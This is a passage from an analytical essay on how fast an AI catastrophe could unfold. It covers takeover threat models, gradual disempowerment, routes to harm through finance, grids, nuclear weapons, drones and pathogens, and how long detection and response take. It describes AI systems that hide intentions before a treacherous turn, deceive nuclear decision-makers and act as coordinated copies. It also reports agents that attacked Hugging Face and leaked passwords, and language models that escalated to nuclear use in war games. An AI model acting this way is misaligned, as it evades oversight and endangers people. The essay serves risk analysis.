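He supports this with a simple model, in which an AI picks ideas from a pool and tests them. With probability β it picks the best idea available, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a fraction r of the ideas in the pool would work, its chance of picking a good one is β + (1 − β)r. A more intelligent AI therefore finds its next good idea faster than a less intelligent one by a factor of:

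M = [β₁ + (1 − β₁)r] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂)r]

Suppose the more intelligent AI has β₁ = 0.9 and the other has β₂ = 0.1. If half the ideas would work, the more intelligent AI is only 1.7 times faster, because the other often succeeds by luck. If one idea in a hundred would work, the more intelligent AI is 8.3 times faster. As good ideas become rarer, M approaches but never exceeds 9, the ratio of the two β values.

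In Luuk's simulations, an AI that always chose the best idea needed about 9 units of time to finish when each test took one unit, and 902 when each test took 100. Requiring approval for some steps in a digital task reduced the more intelligent AI's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times, because it had been wasting little time before and now had to wait as the others did.

These results are illustrations, because Luuk built the main conclusions into the model. The limit of 9 comes from setting ordinary intelligence at 0.1, and setting it at 0.001 would have given a limit of 900. He also fixed the length of every test, though a cleverer researcher might design shorter or more informative tests, or run a thousand at once. Still, some experiments almost certainly take time however clever the experimenter is.

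In one scenario in Yudkowsky's 2008 paper, an AI works out how to design proteins, orders DNA from commercial laboratories by e-mail, and uses payment or deception to get someone to mix the contents of the parcels when they arrive. The result is a primitive molecular machine that can build better ones. Yudkowsky imagined that this might take about a week, most of it for delivery. But the design would have to work almost at the first attempt, and engineers rarely manage that with anything new.

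Luuk accepts that an AI could cause a catastrophe faster in two cases. In purely digital work, it can run tests in fractions of a second, so the third condition may hold. It may also need no new knowledge, because the dangerous equipment already exists and only a password or an approval protects it. In both cases, the outcome depends on how hard it is to gain control, and superintelligence may not be necessary.

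### Preparing without being noticed

Slow experiments would also be less of an obstacle to an AI that could run them secretly beforehand. The second half of premise 2 allows for this and doesn't require a fast takeoff. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win. MIRI's *What’s an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* describes secrecy as a likely feature of an attack by artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would avoid alarming anyone until it was confident that a first strike would succeed. Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, argues that an AI that doesn't age could spend years or decades gathering resources and influence before acting openly hostile.

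So the growth of AI's abilities and the speed of the final harm can combine in any of four ways:

| | Final harm is quick | Final harm is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities grow within days | An AI becomes superintelligent over a weekend and immediately misuses weapons that already exist | An AI becomes superintelligent over a weekend but needs years to build factories and recruit helpers |
| Abilities grow over decades | An AI gathers resources in secret for years, then strikes within an hour | People hand over more and more decisions to AI until they can't take them back |

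The extinction story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book takes much longer than an hour. The AI escapes from its developer and gathers money, computers and human helpers. Even after it releases an engineered disease, it needs the survivors to keep its machines running. In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky instead imagined everyone on Earth dying within the same second, but only after the AI had secretly spread the means of killing them.

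Secret preparation is difficult because it involves renting computers, moving money and talking to people, all of which leave traces. An AI that waited for decades would also risk being retired, or caught by a newer model that its developers had asked to check for trouble. But the warnings that OpenAI's staff misjudged before the July attack came from agents that were trying to pass a test, not to hide a long-term plan. An AI that was trying to hide would presumably leave fewer signs.

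### Many copies acting together

Premise 3 has the best support of the three. A developer that has trained a model can run as many copies as its computers allow. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, estimated in 2022 that the computing power needed to create the first human-level AI would be enough to run several hundred million copies for about a year. His figure depends on guesses about how much computing power such an AI would need, but the developer would be able to run many copies, because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so large groups of AI agents can already cooperate on something nobody asked them to do.

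Extra copies of an AI can't speed up steps that have to happen in order. They also need computers to run on, and if most of them are in one company's data centre, the company can switch those copies off together.

Acting in large numbers also makes secrecy harder. If each of 1,000 copies had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of giving the plan away, the probability that at least one did would be 63 per cent. Copies of the same model are not really independent, so nearly all of them might keep the secret. But they work on different tasks with different instructions, and about 500 of the 1,200 agents on the message board in July never joined the attack. An AI that relied on a few copies would be harder to detect but would have less power.

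### The case for a gradual catastrophe

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that AI will change the world suddenly, for better or worse. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it are separate stages, each with its own limits on how fast it can happen. Electricity took nearly 40 years to raise factory productivity substantially, because owners first had to rebuild their factories around it. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it was used in no more than 3.5 per cent of working hours.

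Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, for example in criminal justice and child protection. Most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. Hospitals had good reason to be cautious, since one widely sold program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two thirds of cases in practice. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing, whereas an AI could learn in a few hours to play chess better than any human by playing against itself.

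Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods may improve suddenly, but they think the benefits and risks come mainly from putting AI to use, which gives people time to find faults and make rules. One of their examples is the Flash Crash of 2010, after which regulators introduced new circuit breakers that automatically halt trading when prices move too far.

The example also shows a gap in their argument, because the new rules came only after the crash. A technology that spreads slowly can still fail quickly. Electricity took decades to reach most of Spain and Portugal, but in April 2025 the whole grid there collapsed in 26 seconds. Slow adoption does limit how much harm a failure can do in the early years, when people know least about what can go wrong.

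Other writers think the catastrophe itself could be gradual. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, an abrupt event usually caused by a superintelligent AI, with an "accumulative" one. In the accumulative kind, smaller harms such as disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs build up over years. They weaken governments, markets and people's trust in one another until a further shock causes a collapse from which society can't recover. No single harm would have to be close to catastrophic, and none would require superintelligence.

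Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes a similar scenario in which AI causes several kinds of harm, these make one another worse, and the combined result could be catastrophic. For instance, disinformation might make it harder for a government to respond to a cyberattack. Bales claims only that this scenario is plausible enough to investigate. Because he assumes that change will remain slow enough for people to follow, his paper supports the claim that slow change could end in disaster, but is not evidence that change will be slow.

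*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that involves no collapse. Governments, companies and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. A state needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, which gives it a reason to keep them fairly content. If AI did most of this work, that reason would weaken, even if every AI followed its instructions. A government that got most of its revenue from a few AI companies could more easily ignore its voters. People might also find this change hard to resist, because those who still wanted to rely on human workers would lose to competitors that used AI instead.

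One objection is that a process lasting decades gives people many chances to change course, and they have reversed harmful trends before, as when they phased out the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that people might lose the power to change course about as fast as they recognized the need to. Nobody has tested this claim on a whole society, and it may be impossible to do so.

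It makes little sense to ask whether this kind of catastrophe could happen within an hour, because there is no first harmful act to count the hour from. There may still be a point of no return, but people might identify it only years later, or never.

### Two replies to the gradual view

Supporters of the sudden view can reply that AI agents can now harm organisations that haven't adopted them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from outside, though Hugging Face had never installed them. Slow adoption protects a hospital from its own AI's mistakes, but not from someone else's agent that can reach its computers over the internet. The July attack also began in a developer's internal tests, before any release of the research model most of the agents ran on. This is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks come mainly from AI in use. They could fairly answer that the damage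 was limited, and that one organisation's losses are weak evidence about larger harms. Many power stations and factories also keep their most dangerous controls separate from the internet, so the argument about outside agents applies less to them.

The second reply is that gradual decline can end suddenly. Kasirzadeh's own hypothesis includes such an ending, in which a modest shock to a weakened society is enough to set off failures that spread from one system to the next. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a similar scenario, in which people come to rely over many years on automated systems they don't fully understand. Then a war or a natural disaster disrupts some of these systems, and the rest stop behaving as expected in quick succession.

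IST's *Q&A* (2026), in which three authors discuss their report for the Institute for Security and Technology, takes the same position. It borrows Ernest Hemingway's description of going bankrupt, "gradually, and then suddenly". The report ranks warning signs that people are losing control of AI on its own five-level scale. The important step is from the third level to the fourth, where people may no longer be able to reverse what has happened. IST recommends watching for these signs from the start, because people who wait for a dramatic event may notice too late.

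How suddenly a weakened society would collapse is much less certain. Electricity grids fail in seconds because automatic switches disconnect the lines. Governments and economies have no such switches, and even their severe crises usually unfold over weeks or longer. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires the collapse to be permanent but sets no limit on how long it takes. If AI agents came to run much of the economy, they might act like the grid's switches, selling shares or cancelling contracts the moment something went wrong.

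### How often the debate is about speed

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) gives a rough idea of how much these disagreements are about speed. It used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI risk. An expanded version covers episodes released from 2018 to March 2026. For existential risk, the researchers catalogued 101 optimistic and 115 pessimistic lines of argument and sorted them under five questions, including how quickly AI could become capable enough to be decisive.

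That question accounted for 21 of the optimistic arguments (about 21 per cent) and 35 of the pessimistic ones (about 30 per cent). These figures are somewhat too high, because a few of the arguments are about other things, such as whether AI would help anyone make a biological weapon. The most common optimistic argument, made by ten speakers, was that AI is not on a credible path to superintelligence in the near future. The pessimists mostly said that technology was advancing faster than people's ability to control it, or that a self-improving AI would escape control.

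Almost all of these arguments are about how fast AI will become more capable. Very few are about how long the damage would take once it began, so the two sides can debate speed without discussing whether a disaster could happen within an hour.

The study is better evidence of what prominent people talk about than of how many experts hold each view, because the guests on one podcast are not a representative sample of experts. The guests are famous, many build AI for a living, and some were interviewed years before AI agents existed. Language models did most of the sorting, although two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 sample arguments without reservation.

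Truong and colleagues also compared individual speakers. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who thinks the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy, who thinks they are not, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, whether well-behaved AI systems could repair the damage done by a dangerous one, and whether the history of fixing past technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt.

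### Where the two views part

Much of the apparent conflict between sudden and gradual accounts comes from measuring the length of different stages of the same process. Yampolskiy's scenario of a patient AI and Kasirzadeh's scenario of a weakened society both have a latent period of years followed by a final stage that might be short.

The main disagreement is over whether people would notice the slow build-up to a catastrophe. MIRI expects a dangerous AI to hide its intentions until it can win, so the systems people catch will tend to be the less capable ones. Christiano expects weaker systems to cause visible trouble first, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to learn from each failure, as they did after the Flash Crash. The events before the July attack fit both views, since there were many warning signs but they didn't prevent the attack.

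The two sides also disagree about how far ahead one AI could get. Bostrom argues that a single system could overtake everyone else, which would leave no other AI strong enough to stop it or repair the damage. Hanson expects progress to be spread among many competitors, so any AI that attacked would face others almost as capable, many of them working for its intended victims. The speed of a catastrophe also depends heavily on whether the AI would need something new from the physical world. The delays Luuk describes would then give people time to respond, but most of that time would disappear if existing weapons and computer networks were enough.

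Finally, the two sides disagree about whether people could recover from the first serious failure. LeCun expects AI to improve as other technologies have, with engineers fixing problems as they appear. This is reasonable for losses to one organisation, and usually for national disruption, because the people affected survive and can change the design. Yampolskiy's objection applies to the fourth level of severity, because nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone or permanently takes away their control, whether it takes an hour or a century.

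## Which large harms could be completed within an hour

A sudden AI catastrophe is possible only if some actions can do vast harm quickly. We can check this for each type of harm without predicting how capable AI will become, because a missile, for example, flies at the same speed whether a person or a machine launched it.

The table gives the shortest time that seems physically plausible for each route to large-scale harm. The times are rough estimates, measured from the first harmful act.

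| Route | Shortest plausible time to serious harm | What must already be in place | Who or what stands in the way | Level within an hour | Level it could reach later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis | Minutes for a market crash, hours for a bank run | AI agents at many firms that react in similar ways | Trading halts, central banks, the power to cancel trades | National disruption | Disruption in many countries |
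| Power or communications failure | Seconds to minutes | Access to control systems or a shared supplier | Separate networks, hand-operated switches, repair crews | National disruption, a few deaths | Mass death, if services stay off for weeks |
| Poison release or dam failure | Minutes | A dangerous site near many people, and access to its controls | Safety systems, site staff | Mass death, up to thousands | Mass death, with more dying of injuries |
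| Nuclear war | 10 to 30 minutes after launch | Missiles ready to fire | Leaders, warning officers, launch crews | Mass death, tens of millions | Mass death, possibly billions through famine |
| Autonomous weapons | Seconds for the first deaths | Armed weapons near their targets, with permission to fire | Commanders, limited range and ammunition | Mass death, probably near the bottom of the level | Mass death on the scale of a large war |
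| Engineered pathogen | Days to the first illness, weeks or more to mass death | A pathogen that works | Health services, isolation, vaccines | Nothing visible | Mass death, conceivably extinction |
| Extinction by any known means | Months to decades | Several of the above, and a way to reach survivors | The number of people and how widely they live | Not reached | Extinction |

### Financial crises

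Share prices can collapse in minutes, as they did in the Flash Crash. Full financial crises have taken days or weeks to develop, partly because bankers need time to work out what has happened and decide what to do. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI could shorten that to minutes or hours.

After a shock, a bank can either hold its investments and keep lending, or sell and pull its money out. Its best choice depends on what other banks do. Suppose that selling at once costs a bank 5 per cent of its investments. Holding costs it nothing if the other banks also hold, but 20 per cent if they sell. If the bank thinks there is a one in five chance that the others will sell, holding has an expected cost of 4 per cent, so it should hold. If it thinks the chance is three in ten, the expected cost is 6 per cent, so it should sell. A small change in what banks expect of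 one another can therefore set off a rush to sell.

AI systems can analyse a shock and act on it faster than a committee can meet. They may steady the market if they predict that others will hold their assets, but if they predict that others will sell, each has an incentive to sell first, and prices could collapse before the authorities understand the cause. Danielsson and Uthemann also expect faster selling to push prices down further, so a shock that banks would once have had time to absorb could become a crisis.

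Nobody has yet seen a crisis of this kind. The likelihood of one depends heavily on how similar the banks' systems are, which a bank cannot find out by examining only its own. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* points out that firms can each manage their own risks well and still endanger the financial system through their collective behaviour.

In April 2026 the Bank of England was running simulations to see whether AI could cause this kind of herding by making firms sell together when markets were already under stress, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In the Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee concluded that the risks from AI were likely to increase, potentially rapidly. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, said in June that it was probably unrealistic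 to have a person approve everything an agent does, according to Euronext's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. The same article cites a survey in which 52 per cent of finance firms already used AI agents, though many of those agents presumably have nothing to do with trading.

Andrew Bailey chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the world's financial system for the G20 group of large economies. He wrote to G20 finance ministers in August 2026 that the most immediate concern was the effect of the most advanced AI on cyberattacks. *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem*, by elmerdata, quotes the letter and notes that it does not call AI trading agents a threat to the system. Bailey is concerned that many banks depend on the same few technology suppliers. Even if no bank used AI to trade, an attack on one supplier could disrupt all the banks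 that rely on it, and if nobody knew which banks were still sound, customers might withdraw money from healthy ones too.

The evidence for either danger is thin. The FSB reported that authorities were still at an early stage of tracking AI in finance in October 2025 and lacked data on shared suppliers and on how similarly firms behave (covered in Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up*, 2025).

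A crash driven by AI could plausibly cause losses on a national scale within an hour, but those losses would usually take longer to become permanent. American share trades aren't completed until the next working day, exchanges can cancel trades made at absurd prices, and central banks can lend to a bank that is short of cash. Money sent by instant payment is harder to get back, because it reaches the other account within seconds. AI agents that moved their owners' savings at the first bad news could therefore empty a weak bank in an evening. Deaths from a financial crisis would come later still, through unemployment and poverty.

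### Electricity, communications and dangerous sites

A power grid can collapse faster than a market, as the 26-second failure in Spain and Portugal showed, but preparing to cause such a collapse deliberately takes much longer. In December 2015, after at least six months inside the networks of three Ukrainian electricity companies, hackers cut off about 225,000 customers within half an hour. Engineers restored power within about six hours, largely by driving to substations and working the switches by hand. AI might shorten the preparation for an attack like this, but the final stage already took under an hour.

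Few people die in the first hour of a blackout. The people in most danger are in traffic, on medical machines at home, or in places where the backup power fails. Hospitals generally have generators, and water often keeps flowing for some time. Deaths rise as batteries run down, fuel runs out and homes become too cold or too hot.

Texas came close to a much longer blackout in February 2021, when extreme cold shut down power stations and gas supplies. Operators cut off millions of customers to save the rest of the grid, which was less than five minutes from total collapse. Officials said restarting it from nothing could have taken weeks. The state counted 246 deaths linked to the storm, many of them from cold while the power was out. The grid would have collapsed within minutes, but the outage was so deadly because it lasted for days.

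Power takes longest to restore when equipment is broken. Crews can close switches again in hours, but replacing large transformers takes far longer. In 2007, researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator within minutes using only computer commands. An attack that destroyed many large transformers during winter could cause mass death, but over weeks. The attacker would also have to overcome the different equipment and safety devices at many sites.

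A communications failure mainly makes other emergencies harder to handle. On 8 July 2022, a mistake during a network upgrade at the Canadian company Rogers cut off more than 12 million customers, some for over a day. Many could not call emergency services, and card payments failed across the country. Rogers' staff relied on the same network to talk to one another and to reach the faulty machines, so they needed about 14 hours to find the cause. If phones and electricity failed together, both failures would take longer to contain.

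RAND, an American research organisation, has described a scenario in which AI controls power and water systems, robots and drones. The quickest deaths in such a scenario would probably come from sites that can release something deadly. Precedents include Bhopal and the Vajont dam in Italy, where a landslide into the reservoir in 1963 sent a wave over the dam and killed about 2,000 people within minutes.

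In 2017, hackers planted malicious software in the emergency shutdown system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant shut down automatically and nobody was hurt. An attack on a site like this could cause mass death in under an hour, but only among people nearby, so killing millions this way would require access to a very large number of sites.

### Nuclear war

Nuclear weapons could do large-scale harm within an hour. A missile launched from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take 10 to 15 minutes.

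In 2019, researchers at Princeton University simulated a nuclear war between Russia and NATO, using realistic weapons and targets. In the last stage, each side attacked the other's 30 largest cities, killing or injuring about 85 million people in 45 minutes. The whole simulated war killed about 34 million people and injured 57 million within a few hours, excluding deaths from radioactive fallout. The researchers assumed that both sides would keep escalating, so the simulation is evidence of how quickly such a war could kill people, but not of how likely it is. Smoke from burning cities could also cool the climate and ruin harvests. One 2022 study estimated that more than 5 billion people could starve within two years, though scientists disagree about how much smoke there would be.

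A large nuclear missile attack is the clearest case of mass death within about an hour, because the weapons are already built and in place. Hundreds of missiles can be fired within minutes of an order. A ballistic missile cannot be called back after launch, and no country has defences that could stop a large attack, so it would be too late to prevent mass death once the missiles had been launched.

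An AI failure could start this process by showing a false attack on a warning centre's screens. Suppose officers took five minutes to assess the warning, a president took ten to decide, and crews took five to launch. With a flight time of 30 minutes, the first explosions would come 50 minutes after the false warning. People could prevent the explosions only in the first 20 minutes, before the launch. If the other side saw the missiles coming, it would probably fire its own before they landed.

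Warning systems have produced convincing false alarms without AI. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, and screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without the president. Officers checked the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles, found nothing, and ended the alert after about six minutes.

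Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Ground radar could not yet confirm or rule out an attack, but Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought the United States would begin a war with far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Sunlight on clouds had apparently set off sensors meant to detect the glow of rocket engines. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning, so nobody knows how close the alarm came to causing a war.

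Both alarms ended because someone doubted the computer and had a few minutes to act on that doubt. AI could help by comparing data from many sensors and spotting reflections that an older system would misread. But nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train the AI on simulations and missile tests. Officers might also be slower to question a warning if they believed an AI had already checked it.

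No country is publicly known to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. Britain, France and the United States said in 2022 that people would keep control of such decisions, and the American and Chinese presidents affirmed the same principle in November 2024. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that year that AI would help commanders handle information but must never decide for them. Other countries cannot inspect the systems to confirm these promises. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, called Perimeter, to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the country's leaders. Russia has probably kept it, although most accounts say a human crew still makes the final decision.

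AI could nevertheless affect a launch from outside the chain of command. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), a 2025 RAND report on AI and extinction considered three ways this could happen. A government could deliberately give AI a part in the decision, an AI could deceive the people making the decision, or an AI could take control of the systems without permission. The AI might deceive them with false news about an enemy's intentions or false sensor data. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in *Military Artificial Intelligence as Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, identify six ways in which AI used in, around or against nuclear forces could make escalation more likely.

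Deception looks the most plausible of RAND's three routes because it needs no access to the weapons. But it would have to fool several people in a very short time, and some of them would have information from other sources. As long as present arrangements hold, the fastest route to tens of millions of deaths depends on human decisions. This is a safeguard, but a deceptive system could exploit it by misleading the people who decide.

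### Flash wars

Autonomous weapons could remove some of those human decisions from ordinary fighting. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, told 80,000 Hours that an autonomous weapon is one that makes its own decisions on the battlefield about whom to kill.

Scharre has warned that such weapons could start a "flash war". For example, two countries' drones might patrol the same border, each programmed to fire back if attacked. If one drone misread a movement and fired, the other side's drones could return fire within seconds. Nearby missile batteries could treat this as the start of an attack, and the fighting could spread before either government knew why it began. Each machine might have followed its instructions correctly, as the trading programs mostly did in the Flash Crash. Writing in Foreign Policy (2018), Scharre pointed out that battlefields have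 no equivalent of the circuit breakers that stock markets use to stop a crash. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law makes the same comparison and extends it to AI that advises commanders.

The comparison with financial trading understates the danger of war in some ways. An exchange can halt all trading, but no one can order two enemies to switch off their weapons. Regulators can also study years of records of how trading programs interact, but rival armies hide their software from each other, so their systems may first interact during a crisis.

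In other ways, the comparison with trading exaggerates how fast weapons could do harm. A sale is complete when one computer accepts a message from another, whereas a weapon has to reach its target. A small drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour can't hit anything more than 150 kilometres away in the first hour, and then it has to be recharged or replaced. Missiles are much faster, but armies have limited numbers of them. Trading firms also make money by removing human approval, while a government gains nothing from an accidental war and has good reason to keep control of its most powerful weapons. The exception is defence against incoming missiles, where waiting for a person to approve each shot may mean losing a ship.

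A mistake of this kind can still kill hundreds of people in minutes. On 3 July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats, shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computerised combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them as if to attack. People made the decision, so the case doesn't show that autonomous weapons would have done worse. An autonomous weapon might have read the altitude correctly and still fired for another reason.

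Killing millions of people with small drones would be much harder. If each drone could kill one person, a million deaths would require at least a million drones that worked, got past any defences and were already close to their victims. Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025 used only 117 drones, hidden in lorries, and the Ukrainian government said it had taken about 18 months to plan. A flash war could most plausibly kill millions within an hour if it led to the use of nuclear weapons, but leaders would again have to decide whether to use them.

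### How language models behave in simulated wars

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested whether AI would advise leaders to escalate. They had language models play the governments of eight invented countries. Each run lasted 14 turns, each representing a day, and on every turn the models chose from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to a nuclear strike. They tried five models and three opening situations, one of which involved no conflict. All five models tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and some occasionally launched nuclear weapons. The worst was a version of GPT-4 that had not been through the usual safety training.

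More capable models have not been reliably more cautious. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model announced an intended action and then chose an actual one, which could be different. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used a smaller, battlefield nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or fully gave in to an opponent, even when losing badly.

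Human players can be aggressive in such games too, so Max Lamparth and colleagues compared teams simulated by models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on many choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario considerably affected the models' decisions.

These experiments are reasonable evidence that current models would be poor advisers in a nuclear crisis. They are weaker evidence of how models would behave in a real one, because the models may treat a game as fiction and the designers chose which actions to offer. The experiments also do not measure speed, because players took turns. The main danger in Scharre's flash war is that one side acts before its opponent can respond, which these games did not allow. A model that recommends escalation over two simulated weeks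 would add to the risk of a sudden war mainly if a leader with ten minutes to decide relied on its advice.

### Engineered pathogens

An engineered pathogen could kill as many people as a nuclear war, but not in an hour. Releasing it might take minutes, and nobody would fall ill for days.

In April 1979, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores into the air, probably within a single day. But people who lived or worked downwind began to fall ill only two or three days later, and new cases kept appearing for about six weeks. At least 66 people died. Anthrax very rarely spreads from person to person, so the outbreak did not extend beyond those exposed to the spores.

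A contagious disease also needs time to spread. Suppose 100 people catch it on the first day and the number infected doubles every three days. The total would pass 1 million after about 40 days and, if nothing slowed the spread, would include everyone on Earth after about 79 days. In practice the spread would slow well before then, because people would stay home, governments would restrict travel, and the disease would run out of people to infect in some places.

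RAND's report *Physical Approaches to Civilian Defense* examines three kinds of catastrophic pathogen. A "fast" one spreads rapidly between people, a "silent" one spreads widely before anyone has symptoms, and a "saturating" one multiplies in the environment and also threatens animals and plants. The silent kind is the clearest example of how the point of no return can come long before any visible harm. If the disease in the example above could spread before causing symptoms, and symptoms took ten days to appear, the first 100 infections would grow to about 1,000 by the time the first patients saw a doctor. If symptoms took 60 days, the total would be about 100 million.

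With the ten-day detection delay, health officials might still be able to find and isolate most of the people infected, but with the 60-day delay they would have no chance, even though no one would have died yet. Even then, people who had not caught the disease could protect themselves with respirators, clean air and isolation. Vaccines would come later. Scientists designed one of the first Covid-19 vaccines within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but testing and authorising it took most of a year.

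As with other physical harms, AI would mostly shorten the preparation, by helping someone design or produce a pathogen. So anyone who thinks engineered pandemics are the worst danger from AI should worry more about the months before a release and the weeks after it than about the first hour.

### Could anything cause extinction that quickly?

Killing everyone is much harder than killing millions of people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that a case for AI causing extinction has to explain both how the disaster would begin and why people would fail to intervene, survive and adapt. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption covers only the first part.

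RAND's 2025 report tried to work out how AI could cause human extinction, from start to finish. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for a counterexample. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone if it tried.

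The team concluded that nuclear war would probably not cause human extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or contaminate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

According to The Sociable, the report could neither establish pathogens as a likely extinction risk nor rule them out. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for humanity to recover. A combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would then have to find communities that had cut themselves off. The report also considered combined attacks, such as a pandemic followed by nuclear strikes on the survivors.

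The third scenario came closest to disproving the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change would leave some places habitable, but industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. That is less than the weight of plastic produced each year. The team was unsure what AI would contribute, since the main difficulty would be producing so much gas without anyone stopping it.

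In all three scenarios, an AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintained it had died. Vermeer concludes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. All three would also be slow. A pandemic would take months to spread, secret factories would take years to make the gas, and the planet would take even longer to heat up.

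The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on dangers to humanity, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI much cleverer than people would not be limited to the three methods the team had thought of. This is a fair objection to any claim that extinction is impossible, but it doesn't give a reason to expect extinction to be quick, because we can't estimate how long an unknown method would take. A reader of the reply similarly complained that it should have started with a concrete counterexample.

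The Observatory's second argument is stronger. An AI would not have to kill everyone to take control, and could then take as long as it liked over the rest. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in a raid that lasted about 15 minutes. That evening the Dutch commander announced the surrender of the country, which had 9 million people. So a population can give up control within hours of a small but frightening attack.

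The Netherlands surrendered to an army that had already been invading for four days and could occupy the country. An AI would need some equivalent of that army, such as control of weapons or of systems that people could not live without. The Dutch also regained control within five years, when the Allies drove the Germans out. A loss of control would be permanent only if nobody anywhere could reverse it. An AI would probably take far longer to acquire that kind of advantage than to use it.

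Distance also makes it harder to kill everyone within an hour. A ballistic missile travelling at 7 kilometres a second needs nearly 48 minutes to reach the opposite side of the world, and almost everything else takes much longer. A computer command can arrive in a fraction of a second, but it can kill only through something already near the victim. To cause extinction within an hour, an AI would therefore need lethal means already in place around the world, including near remote islands, polar research stations and submarines at sea. Putting them there would be part of the latent period and would probably give people more chances to notice than the final hour would.

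## Whether people could notice and stop a failure in time

Noticing a danger helps only if there is still time to do something about it. A response succeeds when:

D + J + A < P

D is the detection delay, J is the time people then take to judge the situation and choose a response, and A is the time the response takes to work. J and A together are the containment time. P is the time from the first harmful act to the point of no return. If P is 60 minutes and people take 40 minutes to notice and 15 to decide, the response has five minutes to work.

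Whether people can stop a failure in time depends on which harm they are trying to prevent. In the ground stop of 13 November 2026, the FAA halted departures within 18 to 24 minutes, and every aircraft already in the air landed safely, according to IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*. The response was quick enough to prevent a collision, though nobody knows how much time was left. It could not prevent the disruption, because the halt itself caused it. Technicians also switched off a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers as a precaution, MeriTalk reported.

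In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the agents posted working passwords on their message board about half an hour after uploading the dataset that exposed them, so anyone hoping to keep the passwords secret had less time than that to notice, decide and act. OpenAI, the only company that could switch the agents off, took nine days from the first theft to realise the agents were its own. When other agents attacked its systems on 19 July, its staff needed about five and a half hours from the first alert to begin stopping them. If stopping the agents attacking Hugging Face had taken as long, detection would have taken up more than 97 per cent of the total response time, and a perfect off switch would have saved only the last few hours.

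### Why a missed warning can matter more than speed

If the agents had worked at half the speed, their attack on Hugging Face would have lasted nine days, until 18 July. Hugging Face would have had more time to shut them out, but the attack would still have ended two days before OpenAI understood what had happened.

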